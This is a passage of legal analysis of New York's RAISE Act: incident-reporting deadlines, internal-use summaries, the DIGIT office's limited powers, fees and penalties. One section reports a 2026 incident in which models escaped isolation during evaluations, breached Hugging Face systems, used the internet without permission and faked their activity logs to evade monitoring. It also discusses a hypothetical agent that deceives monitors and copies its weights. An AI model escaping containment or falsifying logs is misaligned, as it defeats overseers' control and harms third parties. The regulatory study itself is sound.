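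The second trigger matters because a company controls when it reaches a formal conclusion. The Department of Financial Services' existing cybersecurity rule also sets a 72-hour limit for the businesses the department regulates, but that period starts only when the business has determined that an incident occurred, according to Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agencies. Under the RAISE Act, a developer can't gain time by leaving its investigation open after the facts have become reasonably clear.

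The Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. Suppose an engineer sees the decisive evidence on Monday morning and tells nobody in management until Friday. Courts ordinarily treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, which would make the report due on Thursday. The company could answer that no single employee had enough facts to form a reasonable belief, as could easily happen at a large laboratory with separate research and security teams.

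The duty covers small frontier developers too, although the Attorney General can seek penalties only from large ones.

### What a report contains and who can file one

DIGIT must set up a way to report that includes four pieces of information:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

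The June 2025 bill required the first three, according to Jones Walker. The last came with the wording from SB 53. The report could probably fit on one page. The list doesn't expressly require a developer to explain what caused the incident, how long it went unnoticed or what the developer has done to prevent another.

A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report". Because this is optional, a company could send a few sentences on the third day, finish a thorough investigation two months later and keep the results to itself. Section 1429 allows DIGIT to consider requiring information after an incident, so the office could require updates by rule.

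Members of the public will also be able to report incidents once the Act is in effect. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the Department of Financial Services confirming this. DIGIT must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. That discretion seems sensible because the public channel could fill up with complaints about ordinary chatbot errors, though a good report from an outside researcher could get lost among them. Nothing in the section stops a developer's employees from using the public channel, but they would not have the whistleblower protection that SB 53 provides.

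### The 24-hour duty

The deadline shortens to 24 hours if a developer finds that an incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then disclose the incident to an appropriate authority, which can be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Depending on the incident, that might be the FBI or a health department for a planned release of a pathogen, or the local police for an attack on a city's water system.

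The 24-hour disclosure doesn't have to go to DIGIT. Because the 72-hour duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, a developer might argue that calling the police replaces the 72-hour report. The better reading is that the developer must do both, since the two duties have different recipients and complying with one doesn't prevent complying with the other.

Read literally, this duty, the Act's most urgent, has an odd gap, because it seems to apply mainly when people have already been hurt and more are in danger. It covers only critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require harm that has already happened. If a developer learned that thieves had taken its model's weights and planned to use them in an attack the next day, nobody would yet have been injured, so there might be no critical safety incident to disclose. The developer would presumably call the police anyway, and other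 laws might require it to.

The duty also contains the phrase "as required by law", which probably means that the developer must follow whatever procedure the law sets for contacting that authority. A developer could instead read the phrase as limiting the duty to cases where another law already requires disclosure, but then the paragraph would add almost nothing.

### How the deadlines compare

The June 2025 bill already had the 72-hour deadline. Its reports went to different recipients, the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Mondaq. California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires developers to report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. California has the same 24-hour duty for imminent danger.

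| Rules | Deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | 72 hours | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | DIGIT |
| June 2025 bill | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery | California Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
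| New York's financial cybersecurity rule | 72 hours | Determination | Department of Financial Services |

Arnold and Llerena note that New York, California and Illinois (in SB 315) define a critical safety incident identically. An event that is reportable in one state should therefore be reportable in the others, if it falls within their geographical scope. If a developer first has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, its New York report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March. If it also counts as having discovered the incident on 1 March, its California report is due by 16 March. The developer would probably write one report and send it to both states.

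The Department of Financial Services has some experience with hurried first reports, because banks and insurers already report cyberattacks to it within 72 hours. The drawbacks of the change in recipient are that the department isn't an emergency service and that, under the final text, the Attorney General no longer receives reports automatically, although DIGIT must consider passing them on.

### What a short clock gains and loses

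The main argument for speed in the legislature's findings is that authorities need to be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". An AI agent that has broken into other companies' systems may still be active on the third day, but by the fifteenth the damage is probably done. A short deadline also leaves a company less time to settle on a flattering version of events.

But early accounts of security failures are often wrong. The people best able to write the report are also the ones trying to contain the incident, and a company worried about missing the deadline may report incidents that turn out to be trivial. Arnold and Llerena think only a small share of severe incidents needs a rapid response. When reporting quickly would interfere with containment, they suggest a simple notice first and a full report later.

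Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

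New York has in effect adopted the first stage without the second. The deadline looks reasonable because the report is so short that it takes developers little work. But most of what the state could learn from an incident comes out weeks later, and the Act doesn't require the developer to report again then. A fast report also helps only if someone is ready to act on it. DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

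### Internal-use summaries

AI companies often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. Narayan (2026) writes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that these internal models sometimes run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. The Act's transparency reports are due only when a developer makes a model available to others. So if a company used a new model internally for eight months before release, the internal-use summaries might be the only regular information the state received about it during that time.

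Only large frontier developers must give DIGIT "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, by default every three months. The section doesn't set a date for the first summary, but the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a cautious developer would send it by the end of March.

A developer can get a different schedule if it requests one in writing, the schedule is reasonable and DIGIT agrees. For example, a company that does its main risk review twice a year might ask to report every six months, but the three-month default continues unless DIGIT accepts the proposal. The request has to come from the developer, so DIGIT can't use this clause to demand monthly summaries.

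Section 1422 requires a developer to summarize "any" assessments it makes, but doesn't require it to make one or set a standard for it. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can encourage companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The frontier AI framework partly addresses this, because it must cover the risk from internal use and is binding on the developer. If the framework commits the developer to an assessment before staff begin using any new model, the developer must carry one out and include it in the next summary. But if the framework only commits it to assess the risk "periodically", the developer may have nothing to summarize in a quarter when it makes no assessment.

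DIGIT must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries and take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to personnel authorized to know the information. California's wording, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, is slightly stricter because it requires "all necessary precautions" and limits access to staff with a specific need to know. California takes both incident reports and internal-use summaries through a single online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act Reporting*.

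DIGIT may also send the summaries to other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena criticize states that restrict such sharing, because assessments of unreleased models may contain information that matters for national security. That criticism applies less to New York, where the main limit on sharing is DIGIT's own judgment.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests under New York's Freedom of Information Law, even after DIGIT passes them to another agency. However, section 1422(6) cites the wrong section for the summaries. It exempts reports on internal use made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but section 1422 is the section that requires them. A requester could argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries, but a court would probably treat the citation as a drafting error, because section 1421 requires no such report.

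### Would the July 2026 incident have been reportable?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. New York's Act was not yet in effect, but California's SB 53, which has the same definition of a critical safety incident, already was. California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

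That is plainly right for three of the four categories. Nobody is known to have suffered a bodily injury, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. It is harder to say whether the models deceived their developer in the way the fourth category describes.

**Deception against the developer.** When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the incident in July, they thought this element was uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, an independent report by the research group METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That looks like deception, apparently aimed at OpenAI's monitoring.

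California's law excludes evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack assigned targets, so KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" that kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. OpenAI could respond that getting around security controls is exactly what a hacking test is meant to elicit. But its own account also describes earlier unauthorized communication and internet access during training runs in May and June, which were not evaluations.

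Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to meet, because an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. The best argument against them comes from OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The Act lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control as routes to catastrophe. Still, an alarming incident does not necessarily show that 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage has become materially more likely.

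The case for a report was therefore stronger by September than it had looked in July, and Snow gave his opinion before METR published its findings. DIGIT isn't bound by California's view and could reasonably reach a different one. But as a new office, it is unlikely to start by disagreeing with the only other regulator that has applied the same wording.

The Act's geographical limit would raise a further question for New York that California did not face. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never released, which may be outside the Act if it ran entirely outside the state and nobody in New York used it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part, and the Act would cover that model if OpenAI offered it to customers in New York. DIGIT might then receive a report only about GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the smaller role.

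If the incident was reportable, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI knew enough. The dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | 72 hours later | 15 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission | About the end of May | Mid-June |
| 5 July | Security staff opened an incident after agents caused an outage | 8 July | 20 July |
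| 19 July | A security alert led to a wider investigation | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach | 23 July | 4 August |

The most defensible start date for the reporting period is 20 July, when OpenAI had come close to determining that an incident had occurred. A regulator could argue for 19 July on the ground that OpenAI already had a reasonable belief that one had. Either way, the New York report would have been due after OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July, so the deadline would not have made the news public any sooner. The 24-hour duty would not have applied, since nothing suggests that anyone's life was in imminent danger.

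If the law treats a company as knowing what all its teams know, OpenAI arguably had enough for a reasonable belief on 5 July. OpenAI acknowledges that a team had noticed warning signs in May, but says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant those signs were. Its report would have been due on 8 July, the day the main attack began, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack peaked. This is the best illustration of what New York's shorter deadline could achieve, but it depends on an aggressive reading of what the company knew and on the fourth category applying.

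Even a timely report would have given DIGIT little information. OpenAI could have supplied just a date, a reason, a few sentences of description and a note that the incident involved internal use. It voluntarily published more. Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would want to know, including how long the breach went undetected, whether there had been similar events before and what safeguards would be in place when testing resumed. The Act requires none of this in an incident report.

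The June 2025 bill would have made the question much easier. OpenAI's agents acted in ways nobody had asked for and defeated technical controls. Both were on that bill's list, so the company would not have had to decide whether the agents had been deceptive. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the incident. It also reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that those didn't trigger the California law either.

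There may be many more events of this kind. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the incident under its law against unfair business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If nobody was hurt and the models didn't deceive OpenAI in the way the fourth category requires, neither state's law would require OpenAI to report these events. In New York, DIGIT would be most likely to learn of such events from the internal-use summary, provided that the developer has assessed what they mean for catastrophic risk.

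## What the new office in the Department of Financial Services can do

DIGIT can register large frontier developers, charge them for its costs, write rules and collect the reports the Act requires. It can fine a large developer $1,000 a day, but only for failures connected with registration. Article 44-B does not expressly allow DIGIT to inspect a developer, issue a subpoena or fine a company for breaking its own frontier AI framework.

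### DIGIT's place in the department

Governor Hochul announced the name DIGIT in her 2026 State of the State address, according to *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), a report from the local radio station WRFA. The Act does not use the name. Section 1420, in the New York State Senate's text of S. 8828, defines only an "office" that reports to the superintendent and is "tasked with implementation of this article".

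The Act sets no minimum staff for the office and doesn't require it to have a director or any technical experts, so a superintendent could keep it small. Because the governor appoints the superintendent, how active the office is will depend a good deal on who is governor.

The law firm Alston & Bird pointed out that the Act gives the department authority over large AI developers in general, "not just those in financial services". This is a considerable expansion for an agency that usually regulates banks and insurers.

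### Why the state chose a financial regulator

State officials presented the office as an extension of the department's existing work. Kaitlin Asrow, then the acting superintendent, said the department had experience balancing innovation with safeguards, according to GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*.

The department's best credential is its work on cybersecurity. Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade. Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses* reports that the money services company Order Express agreed to pay $250,000 for violations that came to light after a ransomware attack in 2022. The department has also started to treat frontier models as a risk to the companies it supervises. It told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new models can be a reason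 to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

The department already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, so it knows how to run an office that industry pays for. Narayan argues that it could also share confidential AI safety reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

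The argument against choosing the department is that it has no track record with frontier models. An examiner who checks a bank's cybersecurity can ask whether it encrypts customer data and judge the answer against decades of practice. A frontier AI framework has to explain how a developer decides whether a model gives dangerous help to someone making a pathogen, and there is no agreed standard for that. The department's security specialists should be able to judge how well a company protects its model weights, but that is only one of the framework's ten subjects.

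On balance, placing DIGIT in the Department of Financial Services suits the law as written, because most of the office's work will be collecting documents and checking whether they are complete. The choice would be much harder to defend if the state later asked the office to decide whether a model was safe to release.

### The disclosure statement

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of DIGIT's costs. The codified section 1428, N.Y. General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, requires the statement to give:

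- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its major owners;
- the names and contact details of a first, second and third point of contact.

A privately held company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company must list only those who own 50 percent or more. If a private laboratory with a 12 percent investor went public, it could leave that investor off its next statement. The drafters may have asked less of public companies because federal securities law already requires most shareholders with more than 5 percent to disclose their stakes.

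Which rule applies is less clear when a public company owns a laboratory outright, as Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. The laboratory is closely held, which suggests the 5 percent rule, but its ultimate parent is publicly traded, which suggests the 50 percent rule. The developer would have to name the parent under either rule. Whether it would also have to name a founder who owns 6 percent of the parent's shares depends on which rule applies and how DIGIT treats indirect ownership.

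A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. A company that files on 15 December 2026 would normally renew by 15 December 2028. But if an investor's stake rose from 4 to 6 percent in March 2027, the company would probably have to renew then. The Act doesn't specify how many days it would have.

DIGIT can ask for more than the four listed items, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It could plausibly ask which frontier models a company is training, so the state would learn about models long before their release. If DIGIT asked for information less related to registration, such as safety test results, a developer could object that it should have adopted a formal rule first.

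Registration differs from a license because the Act gives DIGIT no standard for refusing a statement and no express power to revoke one. A developer that files accurately and pays on time may operate in New York even if its safety record is poor. The first point of contact must receive inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies, but section 1428 doesn't expressly require anyone to answer them.

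DIGIT must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, which should make it easy for journalists and rival companies to notice who is missing. The list must not include contact details. The drafters wouldn't have needed that exclusion if they had expected a list of names alone, so DIGIT could arguably publish the ownership information too. Even if it doesn't, someone could request a developer's disclosure statement under the Freedom of Information Law. The Act's own exemptions from that law don't cover disclosure statements, so a company that wanted to keep its owners secret would have to rely on the general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

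### Who pays for the office

Large frontier developers pay all direct and indirect costs of administering the Act, divided into "pro rata shares". Small frontier developers pay nothing, although DIGIT must also review their incident reports.

The Act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to, and the choice could greatly change a company's bill. Suppose DIGIT costs $6 million a year and three developers have annual revenues of $300 billion, $20 billion and $1 billion. If the department charged them equally, each would pay $2 million. If it charged by revenue, they would pay about $5.6 million, $374,000 and $19,000. Charging by revenue seems fairer to a young company, but a conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising or phones would complain that it was paying for other companies' models. The department could also charge by the number of frontier models or the computing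 power used to train them.

An industry that pays for its regulator can gain influence over it. That risk seems modest here, because the payments are compulsory and a developer can't choose a different regulator. A more ordinary problem is that few companies will pay, so if one of five equal payers fell below the revenue threshold, the others' bills would rise by a quarter.

Even with industry funding, DIGIT still needs the legislature to authorize its spending. Neither the Act nor the press coverage of the office's launch in September and November 2026 includes a budget figure.

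### The $1,000 daily penalty

DIGIT's own power to penalize developers comes from section 1428(5). It applies when a company operates without a current disclosure statement, submits false information in one or fails to pay an assessment on time. DIGIT must first give the company notice and hold a hearing. It can then impose:

- $1,000 for each day the company fails to file a statement or correct false information; and
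- "an amount equal to the assessments owed".

A developer that operated in New York from 1 January 2027 but didn't file until 1 April would be 90 days late and face a penalty of $90,000. If it stayed unregistered all year, the penalty would be $365,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to qualify as a large developer, takes in that much in less than seven hours.

The second amount is ambiguous. Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as recovery of the unpaid assessments, under which a company that refused to pay would owe only the original assessment. But the section lists the amount among "civil penalties, fees, and costs" and makes it additional to any other liability. On this second reading, the company would owe the original assessment plus an equal penalty. The table shows both readings for a developer that has neither filed a statement nor paid a $2 million assessment.

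| Time unregistered | Daily penalties | Total if the amount is only the debt | Total if it is a penalty on top of the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | $90,000 | $2,090,000 | $4,090,000 |
| 365 days | $365,000 | $2,365,000 | $4,365,000 |

The choice between the two readings matters most for a company that files on time but doesn't pay. The daily penalty doesn't cover late payment, and section 1428 doesn't provide for interest, so under Davis Wright Tremaine's reading the company would effectively get an interest-free loan. This is a good reason for a court to prefer the harsher reading, though courts tend to resolve doubts about penalties in favor of the party that would pay.

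It is similarly unclear when the daily penalty for false information starts. Suppose a developer files a statement with a false list of owners on 1 January, DIGIT points out the error on 1 April and the developer corrects it on 11 April. If the days run from the filing, the penalty is $100,000. If a developer "fails to correct" an error only once it knows about it, the penalty would be $10,000 for an honest mistake but still $100,000 if the developer knew the list was false when it filed.

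Section 1428(5) also appears to contain a drafting error. It penalizes anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. The drafters almost certainly meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, and a court would probably read it that way.

Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offenses, are available only in lawsuits by the Attorney General, and DIGIT cannot impose them. Some press coverage has made DIGIT's power look greater than it is. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), for example, connected those fines with the registration requirement.

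Companies will probably register even though the daily penalty is low. Filing is easy, and a company that sells to banks and government agencies would not want to tell them that it was operating illegally in New York. Companies are more likely to dispute their assessments, because these could cost millions and the Act doesn't explain how to calculate them.

### The power to make rules

Section 1429 authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". It also allows the office to consider new reporting and publication requirements, and gives three examples: information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office. The last example would add to the Act's own requirements, under which a developer must publish its framework but doesn't have to send DIGIT a copy, redacted or unredacted.

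DIGIT's permission to "consider" a requirement seems to include permission to impose it, though a developer might argue otherwise. An agency needs no permission to think about something, and the sentence appears in a section titled "Rulemaking authority". DIGIT would still have to determine that a new requirement would help safety and transparency in line with the Act's purpose.

DIGIT has clear authority to make rules about disclosure, but its authority to make rules about how companies build and release models is uncertain. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on restrictions of its own. The court held that the council had made a policy choice that belonged to elected lawmakers. A DIGIT rule that required independent audits or banned dangerous releases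 would face the same objection, since lawmakers considered both ideas and dropped them.

According to Spangler, Governor Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch," which would let a developer shut down its AI system. DIGIT could probably require developers to disclose whether they have one, but it would have much more trouble requiring them to build one without a new law.

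DIGIT also can't fine anyone for breaking its rules, unless the violation concerns registration or payment. For other violations, it would depend on the Attorney General to sue.

DIGIT doesn't appear to have proposed any rule by early December 2026. New York agencies must normally take public comments on a proposed rule for at least 60 days, so an ordinary rule proposed in December couldn't take effect until February 2027. An agency can adopt an emergency rule immediately if it finds that public health, safety or general welfare requires one, but the rule lapses after 90 days unless the agency renews it. DIGIT would struggle to justify an emergency rule defining "in detail". It would have a better case for one on how to calculate assessments, though it could avoid needing one by waiting to send the bills.

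### Yearly reports

From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce a report every year. The report must contain anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed, anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the Act that it recommends. The report must leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

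The Act requires DIGIT to send this annual report only to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior members of two legislative committees, although WRFA calls it a public report. DIGIT will very likely publish it anyway. It may be hard to keep developers anonymous because so few companies train frontier models. If DIGIT reported one loss of control that injured two people, anyone who had followed the news could probably name the developer.

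The final text doesn't require DIGIT to evaluate any developer's safety, although accounts from December 2025 described a larger role for the office. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) said it would "evaluate large AI developers", and GRC Report wrote that it would be responsible for assessing them. The final text does provide that large developers "shall be assessed", but in this provision "assessed" means billed by the department.

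### What Article 44-B leaves out

Davis Wright Tremaine credits the department with "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". The description fits the rulemaking power, but not the enforcement power. Davis Polk, another law firm, is closer when it describes an office that will "enforce certain provisions" against large developers. Article 44-B does not expressly allow DIGIT to:

- enter a developer's offices, test its models or examine its records;
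- issue a subpoena or question employees under oath;
- fine a developer for breaking its framework, reporting an incident late or making a false statement about catastrophic risk;
- delay a release or order a company to stop using a model;
- fine a small frontier developer for anything.

Suppose a company promises two rounds of outside testing in its framework, and DIGIT receives an anonymous tip that the company did only one. The office could ask the company about the tip and consider passing what it knew to the Attorney General, but DIGIT has no clear power to demand the test records.

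The department has wider powers under the Financial Services Law, the 2011 statute that created it. That law allows the superintendent to investigate misconduct, issue subpoenas and impose penalties. But it mainly concerns financial products and the people who sell them, and a frontier model is not a financial product. The legislature also put the RAISE Act in the General Business Law instead of the Financial Services Law, Banking Law or Insurance Law, so the penalties for violating those three laws don't automatically apply to violations of the act.

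The department could answer that the RAISE Act made its office responsible for "implementation", and that the office therefore has the superintendent's general investigative powers. This argument is weak for fines, because the legislature listed the violations that DIGIT can penalize and gave the others to the Attorney General, and an agency can't impose a penalty that no statute authorizes. The argument is more plausible for subpoenas, because an office can hardly implement a disclosure law if it can't check disclosures. A developer with good lawyers would probably still challenge the first subpoena, and the result is hard to predict.

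DIGIT has a safer way to get evidence in registration cases. Section 1428 requires a hearing before a penalty, and New York's administrative procedure law lets the presiding officer at a formal hearing issue subpoenas. DIGIT could probably use such a subpoena to find out who really owned a developer. It couldn't do the same to learn about a skipped safety test, because it has no power to hold a penalty hearing on that subject.

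The department also has some indirect leverage over developers. It can examine a developer's affiliate that holds a state license to transmit money, and it can ask banks and insurers how they check the AI companies they buy from. Neither power would give it a right to see how a developer trains or tests its models.

The most promising way to fill the gap is a rule under section 1429. DIGIT could require large developers to answer written questions about their frameworks within, say, 30 days, or to submit the records behind a published test result. Both seem to qualify as "additional reporting" requirements. They would also partly replace the June 2025 bill's rule on keeping test records, which the final text dropped.

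Some supporters of stronger regulation want the legislature to act instead. A proposed second RAISE Act would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models and would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The proposal fits the narrow reading of the current text, but it doesn't prove that DIGIT lacks these powers today, since lawmakers sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has.

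### The office so far

Work on the Act began well before DIGIT had full-time staff. WRFA reported that Hochul brought together the department, the state's technology office and its homeland security division soon after signing the law. Department staff with experience in cybersecurity, technology regulation and AI were working on the Act by September.

On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director. According to Spangler, Gilman is a technology lawyer who was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. His background suits an office that will mostly handle filings, but DIGIT will need other people who can tell whether a developer's account of its dangerous-capability tests makes sense.

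The state promised more full-time staff in the following "weeks and months" but did not say how many. Neither Spangler nor WRFA named a director above Gilman. The Attorney General's ASSET Unit is also hiring, so the two offices may compete for the few people who understand both frontier models and state regulation.

*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports, citing the department, that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, 52 days before the Act took effect. Developers could file early but broke no law by waiting until 1 January, so reports in September that registration would be required in November were slightly misleading. A company near the revenue threshold may not know whether it has to register until its December accounts are complete, and the Act gives it no grace period.

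A state spokesperson declined to say specifically how the state would act against companies that fail to register, according to Chip Dispatch. DIGIT could help developers by explaining before January when it will send the first assessments, because they can't pay their shares until those have been calculated.

### The testing center at Binghamton

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also announced the opening of the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). The center will test frontier AI systems independently, do scientific research and train safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Its researchers will examine, among other questions, whether systems can be manipulated or produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for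 AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026).

Spangler put the founding donation, from the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others, at $30 million. Chip Dispatch reported a total of $55 million in donations and capital funding. The two figures are compatible if the remaining $25 million is other donations or money for buildings and equipment.

The center has no legal role under the RAISE Act. S. 8828 doesn't mention it, require developers to give it their models, or attach any consequence to its findings. SUNY describes it as an academic research hub, not a regulator. The Act's academic exemption would matter to the center only if its researchers trained a frontier model.

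The center might still supply technical knowledge that the department lacks. Chip Dispatch reported that the center will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. Nothing in the Act prevents DIGIT from taking outside advice on published documents, and if DIGIT paid for that advice, it could arguably pass the cost on to developers as an expense of administering the Act. However, the center's staff would need DIGIT's authorization to see internal-use summaries.

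For its own tests, the center will have to use models that are already available or persuade developers to cooperate. Because outside evaluation doesn't count as deployment, a developer could let the center test an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. But neither the center nor DIGIT could compel a developer to allow such a test.

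## What the Attorney General can sue for, and the lower penalties

DIGIT can fine developers only over registration and unpaid assessments, so the Act's largest penalties depend on lawsuits by the Attorney General. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
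- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident; or
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

A court can order a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The June 2025 bill allowed ten times as much. Section 1427 provides only for money, while the earlier bill also let the Attorney General seek an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

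### What the Attorney General would have to prove

In any of these cases, the Attorney General would have to show that the defendant was a large frontier developer at the time and that its model had the required link to New York. The usual civil standard would presumably apply, so the evidence would have to make each fact more likely than not. The Attorney General would not have to prove that the company meant to break the law. Proof of harm would be needed only if the case were about an unreported incident of a kind defined by harm.

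Cases about documents should be the easiest to prove. The framework and the transparency report must be on the company's website, so anyone can check that they are there and compare them with the Act's lists. If a large developer released a model in March 2027 with a report that didn't mention how far outside evaluators were involved, the omission alone would prove the violation. A dispute is more likely when a framework covers every subject but arguably not "in detail".

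It is less clear whether this ground covers the disclosure statement. Section 1428 requires developers to "file" it, while section 1427 refers to documents "published or transmitted". But filing a document normally involves transmitting it, and section 1428 adds DIGIT's $1,000 daily penalty to any other liability under the Act. On that reading, a company that never registered could also face a suit for up to $1 million. The company would argue that the legislature set a separate, much smaller penalty for failing to register.

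The same words probably cover documents that DIGIT requires by rule, since a rule made under section 1429 is arguably a requirement "under this article". That would make DIGIT's disclosure rules enforceable in court.

To sue over a false statement, the Attorney General would need a statement specific enough to test. "We found no evidence that our model helps novices make nerve agents" can be checked against the company's test results, while "Our model is the safest on the market" is hard to prove false. The error must also be material, which normally means important enough to affect a reasonable person's judgment.

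The company could then rely on the exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. In civil cases the party that relies on an exception usually has to prove it, and the drafters put this one in a separate paragraph from the ban. A court would therefore probably ask the company to show what it knew when it spoke, which also makes practical sense because the company has the records.

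A failure to report an incident is harder to prove, because the Attorney General would have to show that one of the four kinds of critical safety incident happened, that it involved one of the company's frontier models, and that the company missed the 72-hour deadline.

The wording may let a company escape liability for not reporting a suspected incident if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Section 1422 requires a developer to report "any critical safety incident", and the reasonable-belief test only determines when the 72 hours start. Suppose a company's logs give it strong reason to believe that an agent has deceived its monitors and tried to copy its own weights. The company tells nobody, and a month later it finds that a fault in the logging software produced the entries. The company ignored a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, but on a literal reading it committed no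 violation because there was no incident to report.

To prove that a company broke its framework, the Attorney General would have to show what the framework required on the relevant date and what the company did instead. The breach doesn't have to be material. A company that promised monthly meetings of its safety committee and missed one has failed to comply, though the penalty should be small. Proof is difficult because most evidence of a skipped test or an overruled safety team is inside the company.

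Section 1427 sets no penalty for a few duties. A large developer must review its framework every year and keep the unredacted versions of redacted documents for five years, but neglecting either duty is not a failure to publish, transmit or report. If a company deleted an unredacted version after a year, it would break the Act but owe no penalty under section 1427. Under the June 2025 bill, the Attorney General could seek penalties for any violation of the main list of duties, which included record-keeping rules.

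### How the caps fell

Each new version of the bill lowered the penalties for any developer with substantial training costs. The first version, which the New York State Senate printed in March 2025, capped the penalty for a first violation at 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and the penalty for a later violation at 15 percent. The table shows the most a company could owe for three violations under each version, if each violation after the first counts as a later one.

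| Text | First violation | Each later violation | Three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version | 5% of computing costs | 15% of computing costs | 35% of computing costs, or $350 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion |
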